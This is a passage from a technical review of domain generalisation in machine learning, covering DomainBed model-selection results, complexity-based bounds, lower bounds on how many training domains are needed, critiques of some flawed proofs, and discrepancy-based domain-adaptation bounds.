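| Validation on the test domain itself | 68.7 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules, but in their own results CORAL beats it by 1.8 points under domain-wise validation. They add that none of the improvements over ERM is statistically significant at the 5% level. They include validation on the test domain only to show how much improving model selection could help, and don't offer it as a legitimate procedure.

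The methods nearly tie partly because many of them contain ERM as a special case. If a method adds a penalty to the training loss, a random search can set the penalty's weight close to zero. Li and colleagues propose another reason, that the methods differ mainly in how strongly they limit complexity. On this view, CORAL's feature matching and an ordinary penalty on large weights do much the same thing, and the erratic rankings in DomainBed come from imprecise tuning.

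### Linear models on fixed features

Complexity is hard to control in a deep network because the learning rate, the number of training steps and the random starting weights all affect it. Li and colleagues therefore began with linear support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with an adjustable penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. They trained these classifiers on features from DINO, a family of vision networks trained on unlabelled images, and kept the DINO networks fixed. A constant C multiplies the training loss, so a small C means strong regularisation. They tested values of C from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰ on six benchmarks, with five random splits of the data.

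Li and colleagues ran each benchmark in two ways, with the same amounts of training and test data. In the first, they trained and tested on separate examples from all the domains. In the second, they held one domain out of training and tested on it. In both cases, accuracy rose and then fell as C increased, as it does in ordinary learning. On every benchmark, the best C was smaller for an unseen domain than for seen ones, which is the direction the theorem predicts.

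Other theories predict the same direction. Suppose moving to a new domain shifts an input x by a vector d. The output of a linear model then changes by ⟨w, d⟩, which is at most ‖w‖·‖d‖, so a model with small weights is less sensitive to any shift. This explanation involves no random draw of domains and no Rademacher complexity, and we cannot use the experiment to distinguish it from Theorem 1.

The same experiment also provides evidence that one regularisation strength can serve both average and worst-case risk. When Li and colleagues plotted accuracy on the hardest held-out domain of each benchmark, the best C was very close to the best C for average accuracy. This is better evidence than their argument from Theorem 2, though each benchmark has only a few domains.

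### Two-layer networks

For neural networks Li and colleagues measured complexity after training instead of controlling it. They fed fixed features from ResNet-18, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, into networks with two layers of weights. They trained these with ERM and seven specialised methods, including CORAL, using five random hyperparameter settings for each. The measure of complexity, which comes from earlier work by Neyshabur and co-authors, was

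‖V‖_F (‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖U⁰‖₂),

where U holds the first layer's weights, U⁰ their random starting values and V the second layer's weights. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖₂ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Apart from constants, this expression also appears in a bound on the Rademacher complexity of two-layer networks.

The plots of accuracy on unseen domains against measured complexity were consistent with a trade-off between fit and complexity. Li and colleagues then recorded a single ERM model every 300 training steps, up to step 15,000. Its accuracy varied by around six points on PACS, about as much as accuracy varied between the different methods over a similar range of complexity. They conclude that complexity is a key determinant of performance, however a method controls it.

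The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Complexity tends to grow during training, so plotting the single ERM model's accuracy against training time, or any other quantity that grows during training, would produce a similar curve. In the comparison between methods, complexity varied along with the choice of method and all the hyperparameters. A stronger test would hold these fixed and change only the norm.

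### Held-out domains or held-out examples

The linear models also allowed a direct comparison of the two kinds of validation. The results below use the larger of two DINO networks, except for Rotated MNIST (handwritten digits turned by various angles), which used raw pixels. The last column compares the values of C that the two procedures selected on average. This comparison assumes that the published logarithms of C are natural logarithms, which is consistent with the powers of two that Li and colleagues searched.

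| Benchmark | Accuracy with domain-wise validation | Accuracy with instance-wise validation | C chosen instance-wise ÷ C chosen domain-wise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 | 6 |
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | 27 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 | 3 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | 250 |

Domain-wise validation chose stronger regularisation every time, including on the five benchmarks that Li and colleagues repeated with a smaller DINO network. Its accuracy was higher in eight of the eleven comparisons and at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The benefit ranges from almost nothing on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, to more than six points on Terra Incognita, where the domains are wildlife cameras in different places.

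Theorem 1 doesn't explain this variation, because two environments with the same n, m and class of linear models get the same limit on the penalty, however much their domains differ. The explanation from shifted inputs explains it better, since a larger shift d makes large weights more harmful. The differences between benchmarks may have other causes too, such as the number of examples in each.

The result for linear models is also the opposite of DomainBed's result for deep networks, where ERM scored 66.6% with instance-wise validation and 63.2% with domain-wise validation. Li and colleagues call their own result decisive and attribute DomainBed's to a sparse and noisy hyperparameter search. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already tried more than 20 hyperparameter settings and found that it made no significant difference to their results.

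Much of the disagreement comes from one benchmark, Colored MNIST. ERM's accuracy on it was 51.5% with instance-wise validation and 36.7% with domain-wise validation. This difference accounts for about three fifths of the gap in the overall average. Li and colleagues did not include Colored MNIST in their six benchmarks. Its domains also change the relation between image and label, while the domains in the other DomainBed benchmarks mostly change the images (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, first version).

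Without Colored MNIST the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, but it does not reverse. On Terra Incognita, domain-wise validation lowered ERM's accuracy from 46.1% to 41.4%, though the standard errors of 1.8 and 1.4 points make even this difference uncertain. A plausible explanation is that domain-wise validation is unbiased but imprecise, because it averages only three numbers when there are three training domains. The imprecision does little harm when choosing one constant for a linear model. In a joint search over learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, however, a setting may score best by chance, and selecting with a biased but more precise score can then work better.

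Together, the linear experiments are good evidence that regularisation should be stronger for unseen domains, at least for linear models on fixed features. They do not test the size of the bound, because PACS provides three training domains, and with that few Theorem 1 is vacuous for every class of models. No accuracy on PACS could therefore have contradicted it. The experiments also did not vary n to test whether the error falls like 1/√n.

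### Whether complexity predicts accuracy on unseen domains

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested complexity measures on a much larger scale. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains. They then computed 40 quantities for the networks and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each one predicted the error on an unseen domain. The correlation is 1 if a quantity ranks the networks in the same order as their error, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

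| Quantity | Rank correlation with error on the unseen domain |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty of the predictions on the unseen domain's images | 0.73 |
| Error on held-out examples from the training domains | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity of the outputs to small changes in the input | 0.42 |
| Path norm | 0.39 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between domains | 0.28 |
| Best of the distances between domains taken from domain-adaptation theory | 0.15 |
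| Sharpness | 0.12 |

Of these, the path norm is closest to the complexities in Theorem 1. It multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Theorists have used it to bound the Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The uncertainty measure did best, but it requires unlabelled images from the new domain, which are not available in domain generalisation.

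Networks with a larger path norm tended to have a lower error on unseen domains, which is the opposite of what the complexity account predicts. The table lists the path norm's correlation as 0.39 because Vedantam and colleagues, as they explain in their appendix, reversed the sign of some quantities, including the path norm, so that every correlation in the table would be positive.

The sign of the correlation that Vedantam and colleagues found could be consistent with the theorem, because the trade-off predicts that error falls and then rises as complexity increases. If most of the 12,000 networks were too simple for their task, more complexity would have helped them. But this explanation does not cover another test in the study. The error on held-out examples from the training domains already includes any harm from underfitting, and from overfitting within those domains. According to the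 theorem, complexity should limit whatever error the move to a new domain adds. If complexity governed that extra error, adding the path norm to the held-out error should improve the prediction. Instead, the correlation was 0.71 with the held-out error alone and 0.70 when the two were combined in one formula for all environments. Fitting a separate formula for each environment only brought it back to 0.71.

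With separate formulas, adding sensitivity to small input changes raised the correlation to 0.83. A developer could not use such formulas in advance, though, because fitting them requires labels from the new domain. On its own, sensitivity predicted well on Rotated MNIST but hardly at all on VLCS and PACS. Some form of smoothness may therefore matter, but the norms in the theory do not seem to capture it. These results aren't specific to ERM. When Vedantam and colleagues trained 3,000 more networks with CORAL on VLCS, most of the measures performed about as well as before.

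The number of weights is no better a guide. In DomainBed, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on unseen domains by 3.7 points. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) suggests the opposite. It trained networks of increasing size on Colored MNIST, with a penalty on features that reveal which domain an image comes from. The larger networks fitted the training data better, but their features differed more between the training domains and the new one. Unlike these networks, both DomainBed networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the larger one may have started with better features as well as greater capacity.

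### The objection to uniform convergence

Some theorists doubt that any bound of this type can explain deep learning, whether the data come from one domain or several. Theorem 1 depends on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the true risk for every model in the class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), by Nagarajan and Kolter, presents cases where a learning method works well but uniform convergence fails almost completely.

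A simplified version with a single domain shows how this can happen. Let each label be +1 or −1. One coordinate of the input equals the label, and 10,000 others contain random noise, symmetric around zero, with a total squared length of about 200. The learning rule multiplies each of 100 training inputs by its label, adds the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. On a new example, the informative coordinate contributes 100 towards the right answer, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 20. The noise would have to be about five standard deviations in the wrong direction to cause a mistake, so the error rate is below one in a million.

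If we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the informative coordinate still contributes 100 towards the right answer. But w contains the original noise of each training example, so the reversed noise contributes about −200, and the classifier gets nearly all of the reversed examples wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was as likely as the original. Therefore, for a typical sample, the classifier learned from its reversed version has error close to 1 on the sample itself and true risk close to 0.

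The largest gap between sample error and risk is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that this rule would learn from typical samples. The ghost-sample argument also bounds the average gap in this direction by twice the Rademacher complexity, so twice the complexity must be close to 1. This makes the bound vacuous for a classifier that is almost never wrong.

A network could do the same with domains, storing the peculiarities of each training hospital in a way that would do harm only at a hospital with exactly the opposite peculiarities. The term 2R̂ₙ(F) could then be close to 1 even for a class of networks that work well at almost every hospital.

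The failure also shows up in how norm-based bounds change with more data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's later work on the subject, concludes that such bounds can fail to reflect how generalisation improves with a larger training set. For linear functions, this can happen because the bound follows the formula BX/√N. If the length B of the learned weights grows faster than √N, the bound rises as data accumulate, even while the test error falls.

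Defenders of uniform convergence can reasonably reply that, in the example, setting the 10,000 noise weights to zero gives a second classifier that agrees with the first on almost all new inputs. The second classifier belongs to a very simple class, so uniform convergence easily bounds its risk, and adding the small difference between the two classifiers' risks gives a bound for the first. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this idea of a simpler stand-in in 2020. It keeps uniform convergence useful for proofs, but someone has to find a suitable stand-in for each problem, and applying Theorem 1 directly to the trained network does not provide one.

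Li and colleagues have a different defence. Their corollary bounds the excess risk instead of the gap between training error and risk, and they say this avoids some known problems with deep networks. Bounding the excess risk doesn't help here, because the same Rademacher complexities appear on the right-hand side of the corollary. If they are close to their maximum, this bound is vacuous as well.

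This weakens the case for using Theorem 1 to explain why one deep network generalises better than another, as Li and colleagues do for DomainBed, though it does not make the theorem false. Their advice to regularise more strongly can be right for reasons that have little to do with the theorem.

### Large-scale pretraining

All of these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Developers now commonly start with a model such as CLIP, which has learned to match images with their captions from at least 400 million examples, and fine-tune it on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already suggested that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet mainly determines its accuracy on new domains. CLIP's training set is also so large that it contains many sketches and cartoons, so the model may have already seen images from a test domain that is supposed to be new.

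*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) measured the effect by building clean subsets of LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images. Some subsets contained only natural photographs and others only renditions such as drawings. CLIP models trained on only one kind generalised to the other about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise across domains thus came from training on those domains.

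Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much fine-tuning adds to what a model learned in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, they computed an alignment score for each test image, which measured how closely CLIP's representation of the image matched its representation of a caption with the correct class name, such as "A photo of a dog". After they fine-tuned on other domains, accuracy was close to zero for the images with the lowest scores and nearly perfect for those with the highest. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the LAION-400M collection was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. Part of the alignment score's predictive strength comes from its use of the correct label, because an ambiguous or mislabelled image will tend to score low before fine-tuning and count as an error afterwards.

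Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split five DomainBed benchmarks into images the pretrained model had already learned well and images it had not. On the well-learned images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On the others, every method did poorly, and the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of older ones.

Many recent methods, including CLIPood, use regularisation to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. This is one way to follow the advice to limit complexity, since distance from the starting weights is one of the quantities that bounds for neural networks use to measure it. Staying close helps on images that the pretrained model already represents well. It cannot help much on other images, because the model has to move away from its starting weights to get them right.

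## How many domains are needed, and whether any method can beat ERM

Under Theorem 1, the last penalty term falls to 0.1 at about 1,660 training domains. That number could be too pessimistic, because ERM may need fewer domains than its proof suggests, and some other method may need fewer than ERM. An upper bound for ERM cannot rule out either possibility, but a lower bound can limit both, because it gives an excess risk that every learning method must incur on at least one environment in a given set.

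Theorists usually work with the minimax excess risk. For a class F and a set of environments it is

M = inf over A of sup over ℰ of { 𝔼[Lᴱ(A(S))] − Lᴱ(f*) },

where S is the training data, A(S) is the model that method A returns, and f* is the best model in F for the environment ℰ. One can think of a game in which one player picks a method and an opponent, who knows the method, picks the environment where it does worst.

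A small example shows why more data per domain may not help. Suppose there are 2n different scans, each given a fixed label by a coin toss, and each domain consists of one of these scans repeated m times. The n training domains reveal at most n labels, so a new domain contains an unseen scan at least half the time, and any method mislabels an unseen scan with probability 1/2. The average error over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so for any method, some labelling gives an error at least that large. If F contains a model for every labelling, the best model makes no errors, so the method's excess risk on that labelling is also at least 1/4, however large m is. Covariate shift holds throughout, since a scan has the same label in every domain.

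### Upper and lower bounds in three settings

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, prove both kinds of bound for three sets of environments. (Their paper is the May 2024 rewriting of *Finding lost DG*, hence the earlier date.)

**Covariate shift.** If covariate shift is the only restriction, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most

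2𝔼[R̂ₘₙ(F)] + 2𝔼[ sup over f of (1/n) Σⱼ σⱼLⱼ(f) ].

The second term is the complexity of the true domain risks, which is never larger than the one-example complexity in the 2022 corollary.

For the lower bound, let C(N) be the largest Rademacher complexity that the models' ±1 outputs can have on any N points. Environments made of single-point domains, like the one with the scans, give

M ≥ ½C(2n) − ¼C(n)

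for the zero-one loss. The published constants are twice as large, because the proof drops the factor of ½ that turns a difference in correlation into a difference in error rate. Gouk and colleagues also average this expression with a similar one for mn points, but that isn't necessary, since the single-point environments alone give a valid bound.

If C(N) is close to c/√N, as it is for many classes, the lower bound is about 0.10c/√n and the upper bound for ERM is at most c/√n + c/√(mn). Both shrink like 1/√n, which is the sense in which no method can significantly beat ERM. The constants still differ by a factor of about ten when m is large. Because of the square root, the theorem does not rule out a method that needs nearly a hundred times fewer domains than the ERM bound. With three training domains, a difference of that size matters far more than the rate.

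The theorem is also about the worst environment, and its proof uses an unrealistic one, like a hospital that supplies the same scan ten thousand times. Gouk and colleagues suggest that their results partly explain why specialised methods struggle to beat ERM in experiments such as DomainBed. But the DomainBed images were not chosen to be as hard as possible, so a method could beat ERM on all of them without violating the lower bound.

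**Bounded distance.** One way to exclude such extreme cases is to require that any two domains lie within a distance Δ of each other. The distance is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two domains, over a set of functions that includes the losses of all models in F. Each model's risk then differs by at most Δ between domains, and the excess risk of ERM is at most 2𝔼[R̂ₘₙ(F)] + Δ. This bound is useful when there are few domains. The covariate-shift bound still applies, and eventually becomes smaller as the number of domains grows.

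Mixing an easy scan into the hard example gives a matching lower bound. Suppose every domain puts probability 1 − Δ on the same easy scan and the remaining Δ on its own scan from the coin-tossed set. The domains are then within Δ of each other, and every method has an excess risk of at least Δ/4. So with few domains and plentiful data, ERM is at most about Δ worse than the best model, and no method can guarantee an excess risk below Δ/4.

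**Shared support.** The last restriction is that no domain gives any set of inputs more than ρ times the probability that another domain gives it. Every input that can occur in one domain can then occur in all of them. A model's risk on a new domain is at most ρ times its risk on a training domain, and the excess risk of ERM is at most

2ρ𝔼[R̂ₘₙ(F)] + (ρ − 1)𝔼[L̂ᴱ(f̂)].

This expression depends on the number of domains only through the total number of examples, mn. If ERM fits the training data almost perfectly, a large data set from a single hospital is enough to make the bound small. Otherwise, the second term remains however many examples each hospital supplies. With ρ = 2 and a training loss of 0.10, for example, the bound never falls below 0.10.

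Problems with only one domain give a lower bound that shrinks like 1/√(mn), and Gouk and colleagues conclude that ERM is again optimal if the class can reach a low training error. However, the two bounds don't quite match, because the upper bound is close to the lower one only when the training error is close to zero. On the hard problems behind the lower bound, the training error is close to 1/2, since their labels are coin tosses that a class of low complexity can fit only slightly better than chance.

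The restriction is also strong for images. Few sketches could be mistaken for photographs, so no useful ρ exists for the domains in PACS.

### A confidence term that shrinks too fast

Gouk and colleagues also restate the bound on the risk itself, with a new confidence term:

5√(ln(3/δ)/(2mn)).

This can't be right, although it implies that three hospitals with enough scans each would make the term as small as one likes. A class with a single model is a counterexample. Its complexity is zero, so only the training loss and the confidence term remain. Suppose that half of all domains consist of one scan that the model gets right, and the other half of one scan that it gets wrong. The model's average risk is then 0.5. With probability 1/8, it gets all three training domains right and the training loss is 0. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula then puts the risk below about 0.04. This case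 alone makes the bound fail 12.5% of the time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time.

The proof makes an error when it turns a statement about averages into one that holds with high probability. It treats all mn examples as independent, although examples from the same domain are not. The bound needs a separate term that shrinks like 1/√n, as in the 2022 theorem. The excess-risk results are about averages, so this error does not affect them.

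### Domains that disagree about the labels

In the example with the scans, every domain agrees on the right label. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) derives a lower bound from domains that disagree. In the newsletter example, suppose that 55% of the shop's customers want the newsletter and 45% report it as spam. The best single rule for all customers is to deliver it. A developer who studies 100 random customers and follows the majority will still block it about 16% of the time. It makes no difference whether each customer has received ten newsletters or ten thousand, because the developer has to estimate a proportion of customers, and each customer counts once.

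The general version has K possible inputs, and each domain assigns its own label to each input. Let h be the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the shares of domains that favour the two labels. In the newsletter example h is 0.10. Even with unlimited examples from each domain, Wang, Wu and Zhang show that the minimax excess risk is at least

c · min{ (K − 1)/(nh), √((K − 1)/n) }

for some constant c, provided that the VC dimension of F is at least K and n is at least that dimension. (They write E for the number of domains.) When h is small, an excess risk of ε therefore takes a number of domains proportional to (K − 1)/ε². They do not give a value for c, so nobody can use the theorem to say whether three domains are too few for a given task.

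The factor K − 1 also depends on how the domains' inputs differ. If all domains had the same input distribution and the learner saw each domain's label for every input, a majority vote at each input would have an excess risk of at most 0.61/√n for any K. A lower bound that grows with K therefore requires domains that concentrate on different inputs.

Wang, Wu and Zhang point out that the DomainBed benchmarks have only three to six domains each, too few to show how the error depends on n. They generated up to 192 by varying the colours in Colored MNIST and the angles in Rotated MNIST. In Colored MNIST, both the digit's shape and its colour can help predict the label. Shape is 75% reliable in every domain, while colour's reliability was drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each training domain. They tested on a domain where colour carries no information, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%.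 The specialised methods in the table are IRM, GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG and CORAL, and all figures are percentages.

| Training domains | ERM | ERM's shortfall from 75% | Best of five specialised methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 67.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 2.7 | 72.7 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 1.9 | 73.4 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 1.1 | 74.1 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 74.6 |

Under a 1/√n law, the shortfall should shrink by a factor of 4.4 between 10 and 192 domains, and it shrank by almost exactly that. None of the five methods beat ERM by more than 0.6 points at any number of domains, while increasing the number of domains from 4 to 192 raised ERM's accuracy by more than 7 points.

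The PACS experiments could not provide this kind of test, but the set-up suits ERM unusually well. The average reliability of colour across n random domains is typically about 0.29/√n away from one half, so the misleading colour cue in the pooled training data fades at that rate as n grows. In the test domain, colour's reliability is exactly the environment's average of one half. A test domain where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time would have shown how the methods perform on hard domains.

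### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead seek a model whose error is at most τ on all but a small fraction γ of domains. They assume that domains are drawn at random from an environment and that some model in the class has an error well below τ on every domain. They make no other assumption about how domains are related.

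ERM can fail when the goal is low error on nearly every domain, even with unlimited data. Dwork and colleagues give an example with only two models. One has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and the other has an error of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but only the first has an error of at most 0.35 on nearly every domain. Their alternative, min-max ERM, selects the model with the lowest error on its worst training domain. This is the first model as soon as the training set contains a domain where the second has an error of 0.5.

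How many domains min-max ERM needs depends on how freely the class can succeed on some domains while failing on others. A class shatters a set of domains, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every subset of them it contains a model with error below τ − α on the subset and above τ on all the other domains in the set. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For two hospitals, τ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, the following four models are enough:

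| Model | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If we remove model 3, no remaining model succeeds at B while failing at A, and the dimension drops to 1. A class of a million models has dimension 0 if every model has an error below 0.30 at both hospitals, because a learner could pick any of them without seeing any domains.

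With probability at least 1 − δ, min-max ERM returns a model that misses the target τ on a fraction of domains of at most

γ = O( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n ).

The bound shrinks almost like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. This is possible because some model is known to succeed on every domain, so one clear failure is enough to rule a model out. Models can't be ruled out this way when estimating an average risk. Suppose a model misses the target on a tenth of all domains. The chance that 50 random training domains include none of these is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so any one such model rarely meets the target on all 50. The class may contain many bad models, but d limits how many different patterns of success and failure they can produce on n domains.

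A class with VC dimension v has a domain shattering dimension of at most O(v log(1/α)), whatever the domains are. Any class that can be learned from one distribution can therefore be learned in this sense from finitely many domains. Dwork and colleagues use threshold classifiers on a line, which have VC dimension 1, to show that the logarithm is necessary. In their construction, the labels alternate along the line, so moving the threshold past one more point raises or lowers the error slightly. The labels alternate in different places in different domains, and for each pattern of success and failure across the domains, some threshold produces it. The thresholds shatter four domains with a margin of 0.01 and seven with a margin of 0.001.

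A lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n also holds, but only for a target slightly harder than τ and with some extra domains added. The extra domains copy existing ones with the labels flipped, so they break covariate shift. Without them, a learner may not need many domains even when d is large. For example, if each domain in a known family occupies a separate region of the input space, a learner can work out the best model for all of them in advance and needs no training domains.

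### Mixtures chosen by an adversary

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) replaces the assumption that domains are drawn at random with a game. In each round, a player chooses a model, and an adversary then chooses a test domain by reweighting the training domains. The player tries to keep its total loss close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

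Suppose a model has risk 0.10 at hospital A and 0.20 at hospital B. Its risk on an ordinary mixture of the two populations lies between these values. The harder version of the game allows negative weights, so the adversary can exaggerate the difference between the hospitals. With weight 2 on B and −1 on A, the risk is 0.30. Gouk and colleagues cite the paper for its result that ERM is minimax optimal in this setting, though the harder version may need some added noise. The player's score is a total over rounds, so it is much closer to an average risk than to the goal of Dwork and colleagues. An adversary restricted to reweighting also cannot introduce a scanner that none of the training hospitals had.

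### How many examples each domain must supply

Achieving a low average risk requires no minimum number of examples per domain. If m = 1, the n examples are independent draws from the pooled distribution of the environment, and Lᴱ(f) is the ordinary risk on that distribution. ERM then learns as it would from any other set of n independent examples.

Min-max ERM does need a minimum number of examples from each domain, because it has to estimate every model's error on every training domain. Estimating all these errors to within ε takes on the order of (v + log(n/δ))/ε² examples per domain, where v is the VC dimension. This number grows slightly with the number of domains, n, because the estimates have to be accurate on all of them at once.

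*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, September 2026 preprint) claims the opposite trend, that having more domains reduces the number of examples needed from each. With n domains, the required number of examples per domain, m, would be at least a/n + b, where a and b depend on the class and the desired accuracy. The argument rests on a learning bound whose proof wrongly assumes that one model trained on the pooled data has a training loss no higher than that of separate models trained on each domain. The separate models can never have a higher training loss than the pooled model, but they can have a lower one.

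Two customers who always disagree about the newsletter are a counterexample to Zheng's bound. A separate rule for each customer makes no errors, while any common rule is wrong half the time. The bound on the difference between these error rates goes to zero as m grows, but the true difference stays at one half. The preprint also reports no experiments, so neither a proof nor data supports the claim of a floor.

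In *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, Zheng (2026) studies regularisation when data are scarce. The paper bounds the gap between a model's average loss on the sample and its true risk on the training domains, but the bound is far too small. For a model that is wrong half the time, tested on 100 examples from each of 10 domains, the formula puts the gap below 0.004 with 95% confidence. The error rate over those 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.016, so chance alone exceeds that limit about 40% of the time. The formula wrongly rescales an average as if it were a sum. Strong regularisation may still be good advice for small samples, but this theorem does not support it.

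### What would let a method beat ERM

The sound results are compatible, since they differ in what the learner has to achieve and in how the test domains arise:

| Analysis | Test domains | Goal | Verdict on ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gouk and colleagues, covariate shift | Random draws | Low average risk | Optimal rate, with a gap of about ten in the constants |
| Wang, Wu and Zhang | Random draws, labels may conflict | Low average risk | No method escapes the need for many domains |
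| Dwork and colleagues | Random draws | Error at most τ on nearly every domain | Can fail where min-max ERM succeeds |
| Rosenfeld and co-authors | An adversary's mixtures of training domains | Low total loss | Minimax optimal, possibly with added noise |

Changing the goal is therefore one way to beat ERM, though perhaps not for large networks. A network that fits every training example has zero training error on its worst domain as well as on average, so training error no longer distinguishes ERM from min-max ERM. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the training domains with the highest loss, stayed within 0.3 points of ERM throughout the Colored MNIST experiment. However, the test domain was an average one, so the experiment did not test whether GroupDRO has an advantage on hard domains.

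Another way is to change the class of models. These lower bounds hold for a fixed class, and a developer who knows how domains differ can choose a class in which the difference has no effect. Gouk and colleagues tried this by placing handwritten digits at different positions in a larger image, with each position as a domain. In some runs they also rotated each digit with probability ε by an angle specific to its domain. They trained a convolutional network, whose pooling layer makes it insensitive to position, and a fully connected network. They varied the number of domains but kept the total number of training images the same.

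When rotations were rare, the convolutional network came close to its best performance after very few domains, and it needed more as ε rose. The fully connected network converged much more slowly, and at the same speed for every ε. The experiment was small, with three random seeds, and the two networks differ in more than their sensitivity to position. Still, the theory predicts the increase with ε in the number of domains the convolutional network needed. The guarantee applies only if every model in the class has the insensitivity from the start. It does not apply if a developer uses the training domains to search for models that seem insensitive, which is a difficulty for methods that try to learn invariant features from a handful of domains.

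A learner also needs fewer domains when the domains are similar, under either goal. If all domains share the same labelling rule and ρ is at most 1.2, a model with error 0.25 on one domain has error at most 0.30 on every other. Dwork and colleagues show that in such cases the domain shattering dimension is at most 1. All of these lower bounds are for learners that see no data from the test domain. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled data from it, such as a new patient's unmarked cells, would let a learner succeed with fewer than d training domains.

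## Bounds that use the distance between domains

Unlabelled data from the target domain are certainly useful for another kind of bound, which replaces the random draw of domains with a measurement of how far apart two of them are. Let s be a source domain, which supplies the training data, and t the target domain. For every model f in the class F,

Lₜ(f) ≤ Lₛ(f) + disc(s, t) + λ.

Here disc(s, t) is a distance between the input distributions of the two domains, and the joint error λ is the lowest value of Lₛ(g) + Lₜ(g) that a single model g in F can reach. This bound can be informative with one training domain, where Theorem 1 is always vacuous, and it applies to one particular hospital instead of an average over hospitals. However, evaluating it requires knowing both the distance and the joint error.

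### From one source to one target

Kifer and co-authors devised a distance of this kind in 2004 to detect changes in data streams, and *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) credits them with starting the theory of domain adaptation. In 2007, Ben-David and co-authors used it to bound the error of classifiers. Their best-known version of the bound appeared in 2010 in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*.

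The distance depends on how often models disagree. Write Dₛ(f, g) for the probability that f and g give different answers on an input from s. Then

disc(s, t) = max over f, g in F of |Dₛ(f, g) − Dₜ(f, g)|.

For the zero-one loss, the bound follows in three steps, with g as the model that attains the joint error:

Lₜ(f) ≤ Lₜ(g) + Dₜ(f, g) ≤ Lₜ(g) + Dₛ(f, g) + disc(s, t) ≤ Lₜ(g) + Lₛ(g) + Lₛ(f) + disc(s, t).

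If f is wrong on a target input, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree, which gives the first inequality. The second replaces their disagreement on the target with their disagreement on the source and adds the distance term. The third holds because two models that disagree on an input cannot both be right.

None of these steps assumes covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes between domains, λ reflects the change. For the two customers who always disagree about the newsletter, λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. But λ can also be large when the rule stays the same. For example, one straight line may separate sick from healthy children and another may do the same for adults, while no single line works for both.

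Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance from classification to other losses and named it the discrepancy. The ℓ₁ distance is simpler and adds up the differences in probability over all inputs. For bounded losses it gives an upper limit on the discrepancy, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, but the limit can be very loose. Suppose one laboratory rounds a blood value between 0 and 1 to even hundredths and another rounds it to odd hundredths, with all 50 possible values equally common in each. No value occurs in both laboratories, so the ℓ₁ distance is at its maximum of 2. But two threshold classifiers disagree only on the values between their thresholds, and the probabilities of any such interval in the two laboratories differ by at most 0.02, so the discrepancy is 0.02.

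Rademacher complexity comes in when someone estimates the discrepancy from samples. Let G be the class of functions that equal 1 where two models in F disagree and 0 elsewhere. In the notation used so far, Mansour and colleagues' result for samples of m inputs from each domain is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

disc(s, t) ≤ disc(ŝ, t̂) + 2R̂ₛ(G) + 2R̂ₜ(G) + 6√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)),

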